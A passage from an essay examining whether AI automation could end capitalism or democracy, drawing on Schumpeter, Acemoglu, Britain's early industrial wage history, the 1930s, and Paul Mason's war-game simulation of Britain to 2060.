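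But the oven makers no longer pay wages either. If they still charge $40 for the ovens, they earn the $40 that the bakeries lost, and total profits stay the same. Profits vanish only if competition drives the price of ovens to zero, which can't happen while metal, energy or land costs money. Wray's argument therefore applies to a world where nearly everything is free. He adds that in such a world nobody would have a reason to own robots or use money. Capitalism would have ended, but it is hard to see why that would be bad.

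Wray doesn't expect this to happen. He calls the claim that AI will replace most workers "surely overstated" and predicts a debt crisis instead, perhaps in 2029. Minsky thought that good times encourage people to borrow until some can repay old debts only with new ones. Wray sees the same pattern in AI, where some lenders lend debtors the money to make their payments. The chips used as collateral lose value quickly, while Alphabet has sold 100-year bonds to pay for data centres. A crash could be severe, but capitalism survived the crashes of 1929 and 2008. Minsky proposed to keep capitalism going by having the central bank lend during panics and the government hire the unemployed.

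### Schumpeter's different reason

The Austrian economist Joseph Schumpeter expected capitalism to fail because of its success. In *Capitalism, Socialism and Democracy* (1942), he credited capitalism with raising ordinary people's living standards and expected it to keep doing so. But he worried about entrepreneurs, who force new products and methods past people's resistance. He expected large companies to turn that work into a routine for salaried specialists, leaving entrepreneurs with nothing to do.

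Schumpeter thought this would also weaken support for private property. A man who owns a factory will fight to keep it, but someone with a few shares in a company he has never visited probably won't. Universities would also produce more graduates than there were suitable jobs for, and some of the disappointed graduates would turn the public against capitalism. Socialism could then arrive gradually, and perhaps democratically.

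Wray summarises this as a fear that innovation would stop, but Schumpeter expected innovation to continue without entrepreneurs. He has been wrong about entrepreneurs so far, since founders built many of today's largest companies, including the leading AI laboratories. AI could still revive his argument if it takes over research and management, because a founder's fortune would then be harder to defend as the reward for a rare ability. It could also weaken his argument by letting one person start a business that used to need fifty people.

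Schumpeter's point about graduates is the most closely linked to Collins's warning. If AI keeps young people out of law, finance and software, it will create a group with the education to organise politically and a good reason to do so. They could become a political problem long before unemployment reached depression levels.

### From unequal wealth to revolt or capture

A political argument that would connect Collins's economic steps to his conclusion goes roughly like this:

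1. AI concentrates wealth.
2. Companies need fewer workers, so workers lose bargaining power.
3. People who no longer share in growth stop supporting the system.
4. Either they overturn it, or the owners take control of the state to stop them.

Concentrated wealth alone isn't enough to end capitalism. In a symposium in The International Economy (2026), Zongyuan Zoe Liu of the Council on Foreign Relations notes that the wealthiest tenth of Americans held about 84% of company shares before the 2008 crisis and nearly 89% after the pandemic. Elections and private ownership continued throughout that period.

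AI would be different because workers would lose bargaining power. A hospital can't run without nurses, so it has to take a strike seriously. Governments also need workers, who pay most of the taxes and fight the wars. In an interview with Pranab Bardhan, *A Conversation on Liberal Democracy* (2026), Daron Acemoglu calls the labour movement an important "countervailing power" against large companies. If machines did the nursing, taxes on capital paid for the state, and drones fought the wars, workers would lose most of this power. People would still have their votes, though, which don't depend on having a job.

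Acemoglu also provides an argument for the third step. He thinks "shared prosperity" was the main promise of liberal democracy and held it together. In *Daron Acemoglu says AI and liberal democracy share the same crisis* (Lichtenberg, 2026), he says he doesn't think liberal democracy could survive if 50%, 60% or 70% of people became jobless and felt dispensable. Those rates are at least four times the unemployment rate in Anthropic's extreme scenario, but people could withdraw their support well before joblessness got that high.

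*The wrong prescription for liberal democracy's ills*, a critical essay in Engelsberg Ideas (2026), attributes those ills to weak productivity instead. If that is right, AI could help democracy by speeding up growth, even if owners took most of the gains. The American record makes it doubtful that slow growth is the main problem. The International Economy puts growth since 1995 at 113% in the United States and 64% in the European Union, yet American politics is not much calmer than Europe's.

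Money may not be enough to restore support either. Acemoglu and the philosopher Michael Sandel argued that many citizens feel shut out of economic and political decisions, according to the Berggruen Institute's *Michael Sandel Interview in Project Syndicate*. A yearly dividend would give these citizens more money but no more influence over those decisions.

The fourth step leaves open which side wins, and capture could happen without a revolt. Matthew Butterick, in *Extinction-level capitalism*, argues that AI could gradually corrode democracy by concentrating capital, even while living standards rise. Comfortable people with little power may not notice this until it is too late to object.

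Politicians can also capture companies. Benjamin Friedman, a Harvard economist, told The International Economy that the United States was already abandoning competitive markets for "crony capitalism". His examples include government stakes in large companies and official pressure over who runs them. Collins's public stakes could make this worse unless someone independent of the president managed them.

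### Sixty years of slow wages in Britain

The early Industrial Revolution is the longest test of whether people will tolerate growth that mostly benefits owners. By Robert Allen's figures, British output per worker rose 46% between 1780 and 1840, while real wages rose only 12%. Wages fell by about 23% relative to output (1.12/1.46 ≈ 0.77). In Anthropic's extreme scenario, the labour share falls by a similar amount, a quarter, but over about four years instead of 60.

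People did rebel. Between 1811 and 1816 the Luddites, mostly textile workers, smashed machines that threatened their trades. Parliament made machine-breaking punishable by death and sent thousands of soldiers against them. Unions were illegal until 1824. In 1842 more than three million people signed a petition from the Chartists, who wanted the vote for all men, and Parliament rejected it.

Capitalism survived all this, so the third step of the argument doesn't always lead to the fourth. But Britain wasn't a democracy then. Landowners and other wealthy men controlled Parliament, and they didn't need most workers' consent because most workers couldn't vote. The period is better evidence that capitalism can survive when the wealthy control the state than that democracy can survive decades of poor pay.

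Workers more than made up the lost ground between 1840 and 1900, when output per worker rose 90% and real wages rose 123%. Allen's explanation is that by then owners had built up enough capital to match the new technology and still needed people to work with it. If AI could do nearly every task, extra capital wouldn't raise wages in the same way, so wages might not recover as they did then.

The reforms of 1867 and 1884 also gave many working men the vote. Acemoglu and James Robinson have argued that elites in this period shared power because they feared revolution. An elite with automated factories and automated police would have less fear of revolution, and so less reason to share power.

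Harold James, a Princeton historian, is more hopeful. He told The International Economy that nineteenth-century reformers remade company law and gave more people the vote, and that AI requires changes on the same scale. He suggests giving people some ownership of the AI systems they interact with, and a vote on how governments design the algorithms used to tax them. He considers a universal basic income dangerous because it would increase alienation.

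### Reform and dictatorship in the 1930s

About a quarter of workers in the United States were unemployed in 1933. Jennifer Burns, a Stanford historian, describes the Great Depression as the last great crisis of capitalism. The New Deal created deposit insurance, Social Security, a federal minimum wage and a legal right to form unions, while most companies stayed in private hands.

Union membership more than tripled between 1933 and 1941, even though jobs were scarce for most of that time. This is a problem for the second step of the argument, because it means governments can give workers bargaining power when the labour market doesn't. Still, the new unions won partly by stopping production, which they couldn't have done if the factories had run without workers. In the winter of 1936–37, for example, workers in Flint, Michigan, occupied General Motors plants until the company recognised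 their union.

Germany had a similar shock, with about 30% unemployment in 1932. The Nazis became the largest party without winning a majority, and conservative politicians helped Hitler become chancellor in January 1933. Within months he had banned independent unions and rival parties. The regime robbed Jewish owners of their businesses but left most other companies private. Democracy ended but private ownership largely survived, which is close to the outcome Collins seems to fear most.

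Unemployment in both countries was well below Acemoglu's 50%, so a country at 20% isn't necessarily safe. The two cases also suggest that the level of unemployment alone doesn't determine what happens next. American voters could elect a reforming government within an established democracy, while Germany's republic was only 14 years old and powerful people wanted it to fail.

### Who would pay for reform to fail?

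Citadel Securities expected democracies to respond to mass displacement with new regulation and spending, much as the United States did in the 1930s. The labour journalist Hamilton Nolan finds this hypocritical in *Capitalists Implicitly Expect Us to Save Them From Themselves*, arguing that the people who expect government to prevent the worst outcomes are paying to stop it from doing so. Ken Griffin, who owns Citadel, is one of the largest Republican donors, and OpenAI's president is among the biggest donors to Donald Trump's political fund. Dario Amodei of Anthropic has called for more progressive taxes, but Nolan considers this proposal too mild.

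The best answer to Nolan is that Citadel's forecast can be right even if the firm's owner would hate the result. Rich Americans also fought the New Deal. Members of the du Pont family and General Motors executives funded the American Liberty League to oppose it, but Franklin Roosevelt won 46 of the 48 states in 1936. Nolan also treats different kinds of political spending as the same. He says even the industry's bipartisan donations are meant to head off regulation of AI, but a company can oppose AI rules without caring much about tax rates for the rich.

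The 2026 votes on taxing the rich support both sides. Opponents of California's billionaire tax heavily outspent its supporters and won, but voters in Washington and Colorado still chose high taxes on large incomes. Heavy campaign spending can therefore defeat some kinds of redistribution while others still pass.

Nolan's criticism is strongest on timing. Roosevelt's victories came after years of mass unemployment, when the damage was too obvious for advertising to hide. Collins wanted governments to act before the damage was done, but donors have a much better chance of blocking a dividend or a tax while unemployment is 4%.

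### Acemoglu on who controls AI

Acemoglu would prefer to drop the word "capitalism". In *Nobel Laureate Daron Acemoglu on the 'brainless' AI discourse* (Lichtenberg, 2026), he calls it "a completely useless word" because it covers countries as different as Sweden, Egypt and Honduras. He says they have only markets in common, which the Soviet Union also had. But the Soviet state owned nearly all productive assets, so the word does distinguish these countries from the Soviet Union if it refers to ownership and paid work.

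Acemoglu asks instead whether a country's institutions are "inclusive", meaning they spread power and opportunity, or "extractive", meaning they concentrate both. An economy of owners without workers could be either. It would be inclusive if everyone held a share of the machines and could vote on how to use them. He thinks today's largest AI companies fit the extractive description because of their concentrated ownership, their influence over regulators, and the data and attention they take from users.

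This concern doesn't depend on rapid automation. In 2024 Acemoglu estimated that AI would profitably automate only about 5% of tasks within ten years. In the Conversations with Tyler episode *Daron Acemoglu on Liberalism, Automation, and the Educated Elite*, he says he would now raise his productivity estimate "a little bit, but not radically", because models have improved faster than he expected but useful applications have been slow to arrive. That revision looks cautious after the progress of 2026, though only faster adoption would prove him wrong.

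His interviewer, the economist Tyler Cowen, doubted that AI would centralise power. Many American companies already use free Chinese models that are only months behind the best, so Cowen expects users to get most of the gains, as they did with electricity and antibiotics. Acemoglu gave roughly a 30% chance that competition would keep the makers of the leading models from dominating. Even then, he said, chipmakers such as Nvidia or the companies that build applications might collect the profits instead.

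Jean-Paul Carvalho, an Oxford economist, also considers competition policy a critical safeguard, along with changes to political institutions. He warns that without these measures, inequality could far exceed anything seen before and the expected surge in growth might never happen.

Acemoglu wants developers to build "pro-worker AI", which would help nurses or electricians do work they couldn't do before. He doesn't want a regulator to approve each use. He argues that anything as important as AI needs democratic control, and he has proposed keeping AI systems within safe domains. In *The Acemoglu-Gans Exchange on AI* (2026), the economist Joshua Gans objects that such limits would leave experimentation "in the hands of the few". If he is right, limits meant to protect the public could help the largest companies keep out rivals.

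*The Call for Working-Class Liberalism Is Coming From Inside the House* (2026), a left-wing review in Jacobin, argues that an extractive system may last longer than Acemoglu expects, because China leads in several technologies without the inclusive institutions he associates with innovation. It also calls for more attention to how institutions come about and whose power they protect. Workers need some power to win institutions that protect them, so waiting until AI has weakened their position is risky.

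### A simulation of Britain to 2060

In *Will AI kill capitalism?*, the British journalist Paul Mason (2026) designed a war game to model the struggle over AI's gains. The five factions are the state, established British companies, workers, the American AI giants and China. Over six electoral cycles, each faction chooses tactics, from attempts to coexist to drastic moves such as a mass strike or a ban on corporate ownership of AI. The factions remember what failed before and can hold grudges.

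In the game, if support for democratic, centrist government falls below 40% of the electorate, the state has to side with either British companies or American ones against the other. Mason played the game with people and also ran it tens of thousands of times on a computer, as a Monte Carlo simulation. No matter how he changed the starting values, he never got a stable capitalism by 2060.

In almost every run where the state stayed democratic, it joined British companies and workers against the American giants. This left Britain with second-rate AI and lower productivity. In many runs Britain became "post-capitalist", which for Mason means less work, incomes that don't depend on hours worked, and more exchange outside markets.

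The simulation can't give the probability of any of this. So many starting values lead to the same result that the rules have probably produced it. One important rule is that the state must choose an ally because, with wages collapsing, only corporation tax is left to fund it. But Britain's value-added tax, a tax on spending, raises nearly twice as much as corporation tax. Its revenue would fall if workers had less to spend, though owners and foreign visitors would still pay it.

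The chance of a fall in support also grows with the number of cycles. Suppose, with invented numbers, that support has a 15% chance of falling below 40% in each cycle. The chance of at least one fall over six cycles is then 1 − 0.85^6, or 62%. If the chance is 30% per cycle, the six-cycle figure is 88%. Whether such a fall ends capitalism depends on whether the country can recover, as Germany did after 1945.

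Mason used variables similar to Anthropic's. The company's scenarios stop at 2030 and don't include probabilities. Mason also has a stake in the result, because he predicted a post-capitalist economy in a 2015 book. He was calmer in an earlier column for The New World, *Will AI destroy capitalism?* He thought AI was giving workers more power in the short run, and admitted he didn't know where it would lead.

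The simulation's most useful result is the alliance that repeatedly forms in it. The argument about revolt and capture treats owners as one group, but a British supermarket loses money if its customers have none, and it has to pay whatever an American AI company charges. Businesses like that could support redistribution out of self-interest. American supermarkets have the same interest, though the US government also gains when American AI companies earn profits abroad.

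### Slow change and broad prosperity

In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) expect AI to transform society but think people and organisations will set the pace. One of their examples is medicine, where AI may find promising drugs quickly but clinical trials still take years. They see existing institutions as a source of stability but want serious reforms so that AI's benefits arrive sooner.

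If they are right, a collapse by 2030 is unlikely, and governments have time to see which jobs disappear and adjust. But slow change isn't always safe. The British wage stagnation lasted two generations without forcing Parliament to share much power. Mason reports that Britain's fiscal watchdog has considered an extreme scenario in which wages fall from 40% of GDP to 20% by 2075. A decline that slow might never produce an emergency like the one that got the New Deal through Congress.

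Others expect AI to make most people better off. In *The death of humanity*, Stephen Messer (2026) points out that earlier predictions of mass job losses failed. He cites a PwC report that headcount grew 52% faster in the industries most exposed to AI than in the least exposed. He also argues that past technologies created more jobs than they destroyed. For example, he says the car industry came to employ more Americans than the horse economy had. Messer accuses AI's critics of having a vested interest in fear, but he has one in optimism because he co-founded Collective[i], an AI company.

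Messer's evidence is good on what has happened so far but weaker on the future. The drivers and stable hands who lost work to cars could learn to do things that cars couldn't, but the horses could not, and the number of horses and mules on American farms fell from about 26 million in the 1910s to about 3 million in 1960. Workers will end up like the drivers rather than the horses only if people keep finding tasks that AI can't do more cheaply. Messer also accepts that the new jobs come "on a lag", which for a British weaver in 1811 could be longer than the rest of his life.

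Peter Harrell, a former White House official, has a more specific plan for spreading the gains. He told The International Economy that inventions made mostly by AI should get little or no patent or copyright protection, so that anyone could copy them. The average American spends more than $3,000 a year on software and digital services and could save much of that. AI companies would earn less from each invention and might invest less, but they would have less money to spend on politics.

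Ben Harris of the Brookings Institution makes a simpler case for capitalism's survival, which is that the alternatives have "failed spectacularly". Voters angry about AI still need something to replace capitalism with, and memories of the Soviet Union make it hard to persuade them to accept public ownership of everything. They are more likely to demand higher taxes, a dividend or limits on AI companies than to abolish private property. Harris's argument is much weaker against the risk of capture, because owners who take control of the state don't need to offer voters a better system.
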